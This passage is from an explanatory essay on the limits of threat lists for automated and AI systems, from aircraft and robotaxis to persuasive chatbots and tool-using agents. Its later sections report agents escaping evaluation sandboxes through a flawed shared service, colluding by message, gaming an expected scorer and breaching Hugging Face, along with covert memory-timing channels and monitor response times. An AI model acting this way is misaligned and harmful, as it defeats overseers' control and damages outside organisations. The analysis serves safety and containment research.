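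Genin, Papusha and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* that these networks have become a standard benchmark and that researchers have since verified about 50 of their properties. The team still asks whether a whole collision avoidance system of this kind can be verified as safe, even in principle, and studies the question with a simplified two-dimensional model. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are often used to process images. But verifying what a network does with an image still requires someone to define which images show, for example, a pedestrian.

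### Cars on public roads

The *operational design domain* of an automated car is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. These conditions are like the assumptions of a proof, but somebody or something has to notice when they no longer hold. Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that a car without a human driver needs another way to enforce these limits and deal with surprises. Stopping is not always the right response, because a robotaxi that stops to avoid a crash can block emergency vehicles, which has been a problem in San Francisco (Koopman and Widen, 2024).

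The international standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though nothing in the car is broken. For example, low sun may dazzle a camera that is in perfect working order. The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Engineers know that the car copes | Engineers know that the car may cause harm |
| **Unknown** | The car would cope, but nobody has considered the scenario | The car may cause harm, and nobody has considered the scenario |

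Developers try to shrink both unsafe areas. They can deal with known problems by improving the car or restricting where it drives, but they have to discover unknown ones first, usually by testing.

Koopman (2018) explains why this may be slow. He compares two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles:

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
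| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles of testing | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing those seen | Very long, if every fix works | 1.01 million miles |

Both cars meet about a thousand surprises during the test. The second car's developers might fix nearly a thousand separate problems and make it only 1% better. They could foresee this from the Good–Turing estimate, because almost every kind of surprise would have occurred exactly once.

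Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a rather different recent record. In May 2026 it recalled 3,791 cars because they could slow down for a flooded road and then drive into the water. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that, as a temporary remedy, the company tightened its weather limits and changed its maps, which narrowed the operational design domain. In June it recalled 3,871 cars after at least 13 incidents on closed freeways, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

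Bauranov (2026), in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, argues that the robotaxi industry's problem is that the same accidents keep happening, and cites more than 20 incidents with stopped school buses in one school year. A driving instructor could have listed all of the hazards behind these accidents. Bauranov wants companies to share what they learn about hazards, as airlines do.

But recalls are a biased sample of failures, because thirteen similar incidents are likely to prompt a recall, while thirteen unrelated ones may each look like bad luck. Waymo's record therefore shows that common problems remain, but is weak evidence about how many rare ones there are.

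A driverless car can be safer than human drivers even if nobody can list every situation it will meet. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its driverless cars had about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries over 56.7 million miles than expected from human drivers. Deaths are too rare to compare over that distance. At one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for US drivers, cars would have a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without one. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman adds that even a record of 300 million miles without a death might not apply to the car's latest software.

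### Changing the surroundings to fit the machine

People can change a machine's surroundings instead of preparing it for everything it may meet. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this *envelopment*, a term from industrial robotics, where a robot's envelope is the space it works in. A dishwasher doesn't need to recognise a sink or pick up a slippery plate, because its designers built a box in which spraying hot water is enough to clean the dishes. Similarly, railway tracks, fences and signals remove most of the choices involved in driving a car.

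Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, suggests constraining AI systems within such environments, physical or virtual, instead of requiring people to understand the systems' reasoning. But to build a suitable envelope, people must know enough about the system, including its inputs, its possible outputs and the boundaries within which it works.

Envelopment can have serious drawbacks. A city could give robotaxis their own fenced lanes and ban pedestrians from them, but the cars would then be much less useful, and everyone else would lose part of the street. An envelope also has to stay intact. The rail that broke at Adamuz was part of the structure that makes trains predictable.

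### Accidents and deliberate search

The methods in this section mostly deal with faults and accidents around a fixed controller. Engineers can concentrate on the likely dangers because nobody is choosing the faults to exploit gaps in their testing. They also can't rule out every failure. Corso, a researcher interviewed by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, says that you can "always find some pathological situation" that will make an automated car crash in a city, so engineers look for the most likely failures.

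This priority makes less sense if an agent is searching for a way to cause a crash. Suppose a crash requires 30 independent conditions, each of which holds half the time. By chance, they all hold about once in a billion occasions. An agent that controls the conditions and knows the right settings can cause the crash at the first attempt. If it doesn't know the settings but can tell whenever it gets one right, it needs to try each condition only once or twice. Without such feedback, it has to guess among about a billion combinations, as it would with a random key. The benefit of searching therefore depends on what the agent can change and what it can learn from each attempt.

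The conditions for ACAS X assume that the intruder doesn't turn. This may be a reasonable approximation for two airliners that meet by accident, but a hostile pilot could turn towards the other aircraft after seeing it climb. Even a hostile pilot who flew straight could aim for one of the states where the table's advice fails the conditions. Only about one state in 20,000 failed in the most favourable of the team's comparisons, but a pilot who knew the table could look for one deliberately.

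The interlocking proof holds up better because the model checker covered every order of requests, however unlikely. If the model is accurate, an agent that can only request routes can't cause a collision by searching for a clever sequence. The proof doesn't protect against an agent that can also rewrite the station's rules or drive a train past a red signal.

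## AI systems that answer or choose from a fixed list

The proof about the Namêche interlocking covers every order of requests because engineers know what the points and signals will do with each one. Many AI systems also choose from a short list, but doctors, shoppers or voters act on their choices, and nobody has a complete model of those people. Five questions help show how complete a threat list for such a system can be:

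1. Can people list the system's possible outputs?
2. Can they bound the effects of those outputs?
3. Do they understand whatever carries the outputs out?
4. Do other people or programs act on the results?
5. Does the system act repeatedly and get feedback?

The last three concern ways a bound might fail. Thompson's chip had properties that its description left out, people may react unexpectedly, and steps that are harmless on their own may together cause harm.

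| | X-ray classifier | Recommender | Proof writer | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outputs listed?** | Yes | Yes, one at a time | No | Not usefully |
| **Effects bounded?** | Largely | Only some | Only the truth of checked theorems | No |
| **Carrier understood?** | Mostly, if staff follow fixed procedures | No | The proof checker, yes | No |
| **Who acts on the results?** | Doctors | Users and the people who make the content | Mathematicians | Readers |
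| **Repeated, with feedback?** | Only if the hospital retrains it | Yes | To some extent | Yes, within each conversation |

### A classifier with three labels

Suppose a hospital uses a program that labels every chest X-ray "clear", "pneumonia" or "possible tumour". If each patient belongs to exactly one of these groups, there are nine combinations of label and true condition, and six of them are mistakes. Staff can go through all six and work out what the hospital would do after each one. The worst is probably "clear" for a patient with a tumour, who would then go home untreated. If a radiologist rereads every "clear" scan within a week and spots the tumour, the mistake delays treatment by at most a week.

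This bound holds whatever caused the mistake, which matters because the causes are hard to list. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that neural networks trained to detect pneumonia could also tell which hospital system an X-ray came from, and often did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data. If one hospital treats more pneumonia patients than another, signs of where a scan was taken help a network predict pneumonia until it is used at a new hospital. A mistake caused by this fault, or by one that nobody has discovered, is still one of the six wrong labels.

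It doesn't cover patients outside the three groups, such as someone with a broken rib or both pneumonia and a tumour. The second reading may also be less independent than it looks, because a radiologist who has seen the word "clear" may search less carefully. The bound applies to only one patient. A faulty software update could mislabel every scan, so a hospital that takes 500 scans a day and checks the program's accuracy weekly could have 3,500 wrong labels before anyone noticed. Staff can deal with most of these problems by changing the hospital's procedures, without knowing more about the network.

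### A recommender

A recommender chooses which posts, videos or products to show someone. Reviewers could in principle approve every item in advance, but a post's effect on a reader may depend on the posts before it. A service that fills a feed with 20 of 1,000 approved posts has about 8 × 10⁵⁹ possible sequences.

Changing which posts people see first can affect their attitudes. In a field experiment reported in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of the social network X for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and the researchers' software moved them up some people's feeds and down others'. People felt colder towards the other party when these posts were moved up and warmer when they were moved down, by a little over two points on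 a scale from 0 to 100.

Two points is a small average effect, and because the researchers chose what to promote, the experiment doesn't show that a recommender would discover this kind of influence by itself. But a recommender rewarded for clicks can try an order, see whether the user clicks, and try another, millions of times a day. It can find an order that works without a theory of politics, just as evolution produced working circuits without a theory of electronics. The list of items also changes, because people make more of whatever gets recommended.

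A threat list for a recommender could cover items that are harmful on their own. The service could also limit sequences of items without listing them, for example by showing a user at most two videos about dieting a day. This rule limits exposure on that service, but someone still has to think of dieting as a danger. The list could not cover every effect that individually harmless items might have together over several years, and a ten-day experiment provides little evidence about those effects.

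### Proofs with and without a checker

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results came with a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 216 main results have no Lean version.

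As with the provability oracle's positive answers, nobody has to trust the author of a proof that passes Lean, but the formal statement must mean what the manuscript claims. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so Lean accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. This is true of Lean's subtraction, but it would mislead a reader who thought it meant ordinary subtraction. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* also notes that mathematicians still need to assess the assumptions and significance of a checked result.

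Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the unchecked manuscripts and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. Sign errors are familiar from algebra, so any list of threats to a proof could include them, but knowing that they happen doesn't show where one is in a long manuscript. Lean, by contrast, would reject a complete formal proof that contained an invalid step.

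Readers can't easily make up for the missing checks. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one was verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the 722 to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Checking can take less time than discovery, though. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop an earlier proposed solution to a famous problem about fluids, and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to OpenAI figures reported by Mint.

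OpenAI had been more careful in August, when it published ten results, all with Lean proofs, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean can't detect this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the idea first.

The choice of problems may also matter. Some problems in the October release were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, this resembles Alice's last proposal for the provability oracle, in which the AI suggests the theorems and so gains some influence over what people study next.

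If Lean works and people have read the formal statements correctly, a threat list for the checked results could cover every way of passing off a false theorem as true. It could not cover what the surrounding prose might lead a mathematician to believe or work on. For the unchecked results, even the list of ways to pass off a false theorem relies on readers finding the mistakes.

### A chat assistant that only writes text

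An assistant without tools can only send text to whoever is talking to it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it could write a 300-word reply in 10¹²⁰⁰ ways, most of them gibberish, so listing its outputs wouldn't help. But it can't do harm beyond its own computer unless a person reads the text or a program processes it. "Somebody reads it" is therefore close to a complete list of the steps necessary for such harm, but blocking that step would make the assistant useless, as cutting off its electricity would. A more useful list would need some limit on what text can make a reader do.

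*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI systems persuade people. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and rated the proposal again. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

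The human persuaders included the best of 1,154 people from an online persuasion tournament and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift in percentage points compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
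|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament players | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

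Most of the effect on opinions faded. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated the proposals again. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

### Familiar arguments, delivered faster

Most of the evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that the AI systems lead because they use familiar methods of persuasion better. If their lead came instead from methods that people had never thought of, the systems would be strongly uncontainable.

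The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In a further test, the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed. They also gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them how each of their earlier conversations had gone and what the AI would have written instead. The coached debaters and the slowed-down AI systems then did equally well, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points. AI systems at full speed still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points.

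Slowing the AI systems down cut the number of factual claims they made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of *accurate* claims explained only 75%, and people were largely unable to tell which claims were false. Piling up facts, some of them wrong, is a very old way to win an argument, and recognising it takes no new psychology. The researchers can't say whether it works because each claim helps a little, because more claims make it more likely that one will suit the reader, or because a long list looks convincing.

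But the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade people with information, because this had worked best in earlier research. An experiment that assigns a familiar method can't show whether unfamiliar ones exist. These experiments also measured averages, which can hide rare, extreme reactions. If one conversation in a thousand moved someone by the full 100 points and the others had no effect, the average would rise by a tenth of a point, which is far too little to detect.

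### Is there a ceiling?

Some evidence suggests that persuasion has limits. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages about American political issues, written by 24 language models of very different sizes, on 25,982 people. Persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, so making a model ten times larger added about the same number of points whether it started small or large. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Their remaining advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and a model that already does both reliably can't gain more by improving at them.

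This test used single messages, so the models could not use their speed or answer objections. Models can also improve without getting larger. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites work in which further training made a small open model at least as persuasive as a much larger one. The flat curve is therefore weak evidence about how persuasive models could become in conversation.

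There may be a separate limit on how much an AI system can persuade people by adding more facts. In the conversations, an increase from 12 to 37 claims was associated with a gain of about four points. If persuasiveness keeps rising with the logarithm of the number of claims, another four points would take about 110 claims. The AI systems already wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, so at the same density 110 claims would take about 5,700 words, or 24 minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. Few people would read that much outside a paid study. Because this limit comes from readers' time, a smarter system could not overcome it with better arguments, but it applies only to persuasion by adding facts.

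The human mind seems to meet both of Yudkowsky's conditions for a rich domain, at least for outcomes such as "someone changes their vote" or "someone gives away their savings". Nobody can search all the conversations a person might have, and the AI systems' success suggests that even expert persuaders had not found all the good ones. A flattening curve records what some models achieved and doesn't follow from any law about how minds work. Other outcomes have firm bounds. No message can persuade a person to reveal a password they have never known, or to approve a payment alone when the bank's computer requires two signatures.

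A threat list for a chat assistant could include named kinds of dangerous text, such as instructions for making a poison, and familiar techniques, such as flattery or a flood of claims, but it could not cover every way that words might lead a reader to do harm. Designers can also weaken some methods without listing the arguments. Slowing the AI systems to human speed removed their lead over coached debaters, but it would frustrate users who want quick answers, and a slow assistant can still talk to millions of people at once. For a specific harm, it is easier to restrict what a persuaded person can do alone. The bank does this by requiring a second signature, whatever the assistant wrote to the first official. The assistant might persuade the second official too, but it would have to reach both.

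## AI agents with tools and network access

Developers build an *AI agent* by connecting a language model to tools such as a payment system, a web browser or a robot arm. The agent may be able to pay a bill itself, while a chat assistant built from the same model needs somebody to read its text and act on it. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents, covers chat applications with tools, browser agents and agents for business tasks.

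*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) classifies agents' environments as simulated (such as a game), mediated (where the agent affects the world through people or other systems), or physical. This classification shows how directly an agent's actions reach the world, but not whether anyone can list or bound those actions. Nobody can search all of logical chess, though it is simulated, while a dishwasher acts physically and its designers can still bound nearly everything it does. The five questions about outputs, effects, carriers, other people and feedback are therefore still needed.

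### Four deployments

Suppose a shop's agent can look up an order, refund it and send one of ten form letters. The shop's payment software rejects any refund above £50 and any that would take the day's total above £500. The agent then can't refund more than £500 a day, whether it makes a mistake or a customer tricks it. This holds even if dishonest customers learn from repeated attempts which stories work. The limit has to be in the payment software, because an instruction to the agent affects only what the agent tends to do. The email agent that deleted an inbox had been told to ask first, but it lost that instruction.

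The shop also has to check combinations of functions. "Change the delivery address" and "send a replacement" are each harmless alone, but together they could send free goods to a thief. Staff can review every combination of two or three functions when there are only five, which make 20 ordered pairs and 60 ordered triples, but a hundred functions make 9,900 pairs and 970,200 triples. If the agent writes its own letters, the shop also has to consider everything those letters might lead a customer to do.

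A coding agent writes programs, so nobody can list its outputs or predict in general what they will do. But if its computer has no connection to anything else, the programs can't affect anything outside it while they run there. This limit depends on the third question, whether people understand the carrier, here the isolated computer. It no longer holds once somebody copies the finished code and runs it elsewhere. Complete isolation also makes a coding agent much less useful, because most programmers build on software that other people wrote, so developers often give the agent some way to fetch that software.

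A browser agent has a short list of outputs, such as clicking, typing and scrolling, but the same click may "like" a photo, sell shares or hire a driver, depending on the page. Limiting the agent to reading gives only partial protection, because requesting a page also sends information out, and the page may contain text that misleads the agent. People and programs across the Internet act on the results, and the agent can see at once whether a step worked and try another.

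The makers of a household robot can limit its speed and force, which bounds how hard it can hit someone. An arm with a moving mass of 2 kilograms, travelling at 25 centimetres a second, carries only about 0.06 joules of energy. But turning the knob of a gas hob takes less than a joule, and a 2-kilowatt burner then releases 2,000 joules every second. So these limits do little to bound the harm the robot could cause with things already in the house. Like Kauffman's screwdriver, those things have uses that nobody has listed. The owner can restore some bounds by fitting a lock to the hob and keeping medicines in a cupboard the robot can't open.

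### An isolated test that had a way out

Of these four, the isolated coding agent seems to have the most freedom within a firm limit. Developers rely on that limit when they test dangerous abilities in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to isolate a program from everything else. In July 2026, OpenAI used sandboxes to run ExploitGym, a test of whether models can attack software through a particular flaw. It turned off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities.

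In its technical report on what followed, OpenAI explains that the agents had no direct Internet access. They could install software through an internal service that supplied copies of public packages. But many agents shared this service, and it was indirectly connected to the Internet. Some agents used it to leave messages for one another, and some exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the Internet.

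METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of the company's infrastructure using flaws in its systems and login details that other people had left exposed online. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI connected its agents with it.

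OpenAI's internal tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These impossible tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents were more likely to join in the longer they were allowed to work.

The agents soon found a general way to calculate the secret codes that would prove success. They didn't just submit the codes, because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's explanation puts more emphasis on a search for solutions to copy. On METR's account, someone who knew the real scoring rule might have predicted that the agents would submit the codes and stop. A threat model that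 assumes an agent will take the easiest route to its reward can therefore fail when the agent is wrong about the reward.

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events from 7 to 13 July. It relied heavily on AI tools to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it says these tools are often unreliable. The finer details of what the agents did and why are therefore less certain than the overall scale. The team didn't check OpenAI's account of earlier events.

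### Could anyone have listed the route?

Nobody at OpenAI could have put the particular flaw on a list, because nobody there knew about it. But the shared service was a familiar kind of weak point, and OpenAI had already seen agents misuse it:

- On 8 May, an agent with an impossible task tried to reach the Internet through the service and failed.
- By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, and an internal team had noticed both their messages and some forbidden Internet access.
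- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 4 July, heavy use by agents made the service crash. OpenAI then found that agents had gained administrator access.

OpenAI closed the holes it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got out through a different flaw in the same service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some signals could have prompted an earlier response.

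OpenAI's repairs in early July blocked particular flaws, but the agents could still look for the nearest unblocked one. After 20 July, OpenAI removed the service from this research environment, which blocked every route through it, including those that used undiscovered flaws. The service was more useful to put on a threat list than any of its flaws, because people could name it and remove it in advance.

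It is easy to call any route familiar afterwards. "Something the agent can reach has a flaw" describes almost every break-in, but is too vague to help anyone prevent one. The shared service was a route specific enough to act on, and OpenAI's staff had seen agents misuse it about six weeks before the July escape.

The agents' cooperation seems less familiar. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. METR found that the agents reached some milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. One of the investigators called the incident "absolutely wild" in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The messages in May were a hint that agents might cooperate, but going from a few notes to an organised attack by hundreds of agents would have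 been a large step.

Cooperation also makes rare discoveries matter more. If each of 10,000 agents working separately has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, about ten will find one, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000. If the agents can share what they find, all 10,000 may escape. Developers who estimate the danger by testing one agent at a time will miss this effect.

Agents can also combine weaknesses that look minor on their own. A system with 20 known weaknesses has 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 = 116,280 possible sequences of four different ones. Reviewers can't study them all, but they don't have to if every dangerous sequence uses one service they can remove.

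### Other tests and training runs

Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, reached outsiders. In July 2026, the company disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the evaluations were misconfigured. Misconfiguration is a familiar kind of error, and engineers can look for it without anticipating anything clever a model might do.

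On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training gained limited Internet access by exploiting another wrong setting, this time in the system that translates website names into network addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

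The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents Internet access in 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, or about 8%. No sandbox failed, so the results are evidence of what agents tend to do with access they already have. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI described incidents involving the institute as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

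| Case | What the operators assumed | What was true | Could they have listed the route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests, July | Agents could not reach one another or the Internet | A shared service let them do both | The service, yes; its unknown flaw and the scale of cooperation, probably not |
| Anthropic's tests | The tests would not affect outsiders | Wrong settings left real organisations within reach | Yes |
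| OpenAI's training, September | The model could not reach the Internet | A wrong setting left a way out | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute's runs | Agents had Internet access | They did | Not a test of isolation |

If a route was listed or easy to list, developers can respond with better checks and by stopping a test when an alarm sounds. If nobody could have listed it, more diligent staff would not have helped. The developers would have had to set a bound that covered the route without anyone listing it, or not run the test.

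The cases in the table mostly support the first response, but they are cases that people discovered and could explain. A strongly uncontainable agent might use a route that left no trace its developers recognised, and that case would not be in the table. So although the incidents show that familiar gaps are common, we can't conclude from them that unlistable routes are rare.

### Bounding access instead of listing escapes

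After the September incident, OpenAI said it must always be able to prevent a model from gaining "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet", according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. This requirement specifies an outcome, so it doesn't require anyone to list the ways a model might try to gain access. Agents in training still have browsers and coding tools, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains, but they use stored copies of web pages, so a model can practise filling in an order form without buying anything.

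A system may fail to meet the requirements set for it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes using the company's strongest models as a *red team*, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said that this team found no route to the Internet that it could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. The statement doesn't rule out routes that were hard to exploit, or easy ones that would have raised an alarm.

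The red team found previously unknown flaws that let agents escape from their *virtual machines*, which are simulated computers that share real hardware. It also found that agents could communicate through the timing of a shared processor's memory. Security researchers have known about this kind of channel for decades, but a diagram of two separate virtual machines doesn't show it, just as the wiring diagram of Thompson's chip didn't show some of the influences between its cells. OpenAI repaired flaws and improved its monitoring, but other flaws may remain even after a red team stops finding them, because its time is limited.

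Physically disconnecting a data centre would remove more routes at once. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that research teams would have to work at data centres around the world, and he doubted the extra security would be worth it. Even complete disconnection would cover only the period before release. OpenAI's employees can later let a model use the Internet, the company's messaging system, its code and parts of its infrastructure.

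OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) accepts that developers should not rely on sandboxes alone. It recommends several layers of protection, with more weight on isolation during training and on the model's own behaviour after deployment. Layers help most if they fail independently. If three independent layers each fail once in a hundred attempts, all three fail together once in a million. But if one stolen administrator password disables all three, and an attacker gets it once in a thousand attempts, they fail together at least a thousand times as often. An agent trying to escape has a reason to look for that password.

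Monitoring is one of these layers. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had already studied the attack before running this test, so the system may not do as well on an unfamiliar one. Staff can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, but a person has to give it, and in September 18 minutes passed before anyone began looking at an alert. That would be soon enough to interrupt an attack lasting several days, but not one that takes a minute.

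Training and instructions can also make agents less likely to attack. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its usual product instructions and software could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is a large improvement but not a bound, since a hundredfold reduction from 700 attackers would leave seven, and one might be enough to find a route and share it.

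### Safety cases for agents

Other dangerous industries have long used *safety cases*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for a sandbox might rest on the claims that an agent can reach only certain services and that none of them leads outside. Reviewers would then know which claims to check. The argument would have relative completeness if the list of services was complete, even though nobody could list the programs the agent might write.

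In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries tasks and developers reward the results they want. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity.

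The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the proposed practices, including tamper-proof records, an alarm that can automatically pause a run, and testing every service a model could reach during training. Such testing would have directed attention to the software service before July, whatever flaws it contained. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, where models can reach many more services and the list changes more often.

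OpenAI has already added items to its list from experience. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees using a long-running model saw failures that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, then restored limited access. This is a sensible way to improve an incomplete list when the first failure does little damage.

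The most recent proposal would limit the agents as well as their surroundings. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a system with the intended goals could escape human control if people understood too little of what it could do. They would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and tie the first limit to how well people can monitor the model.

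Such limits could keep agents closer to what overseers can follow. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Limiting each model also wouldn't limit what many copies can do together, as the agents showed in July.

### From narrow to rich

Each deployment's place in the table depends on which harm is considered, and the order among the richer ones is a matter of judgement. The proof writer's place, for example, depends only on whether it can pass off a false theorem as true.

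| Deployment, from narrow to rich | Place | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proof writer with a checker | Narrow for false theorems | The checker rejects every invalid proof, whoever wrote it |
| X-ray classifier | Narrow for patients in the three groups, one at a time | Each of the three labels leads to a fixed procedure |
| Agent with a few business functions | Narrow for financial loss | Separate software caps the total |
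| Coding agent on a fully isolated machine | Narrow until somebody uses its code | Nothing carries its effects outside |
| Coding agent with shared services | Rich unless people can bound what every service does | One unknown flaw may open a way out |
| Recommender | Rich over long periods | Nobody can bound the effects of long sequences of harmless items |
| Household robot | Rich, except for the force of a collision | Objects in the home can do harm that the robot's own strength doesn't limit |
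| Chat assistant | Rich | Nobody knows a general limit on what text can lead a reader to do |
| Browser agent with open access | Richest of these | It can combine text, money, software and other people's labour |
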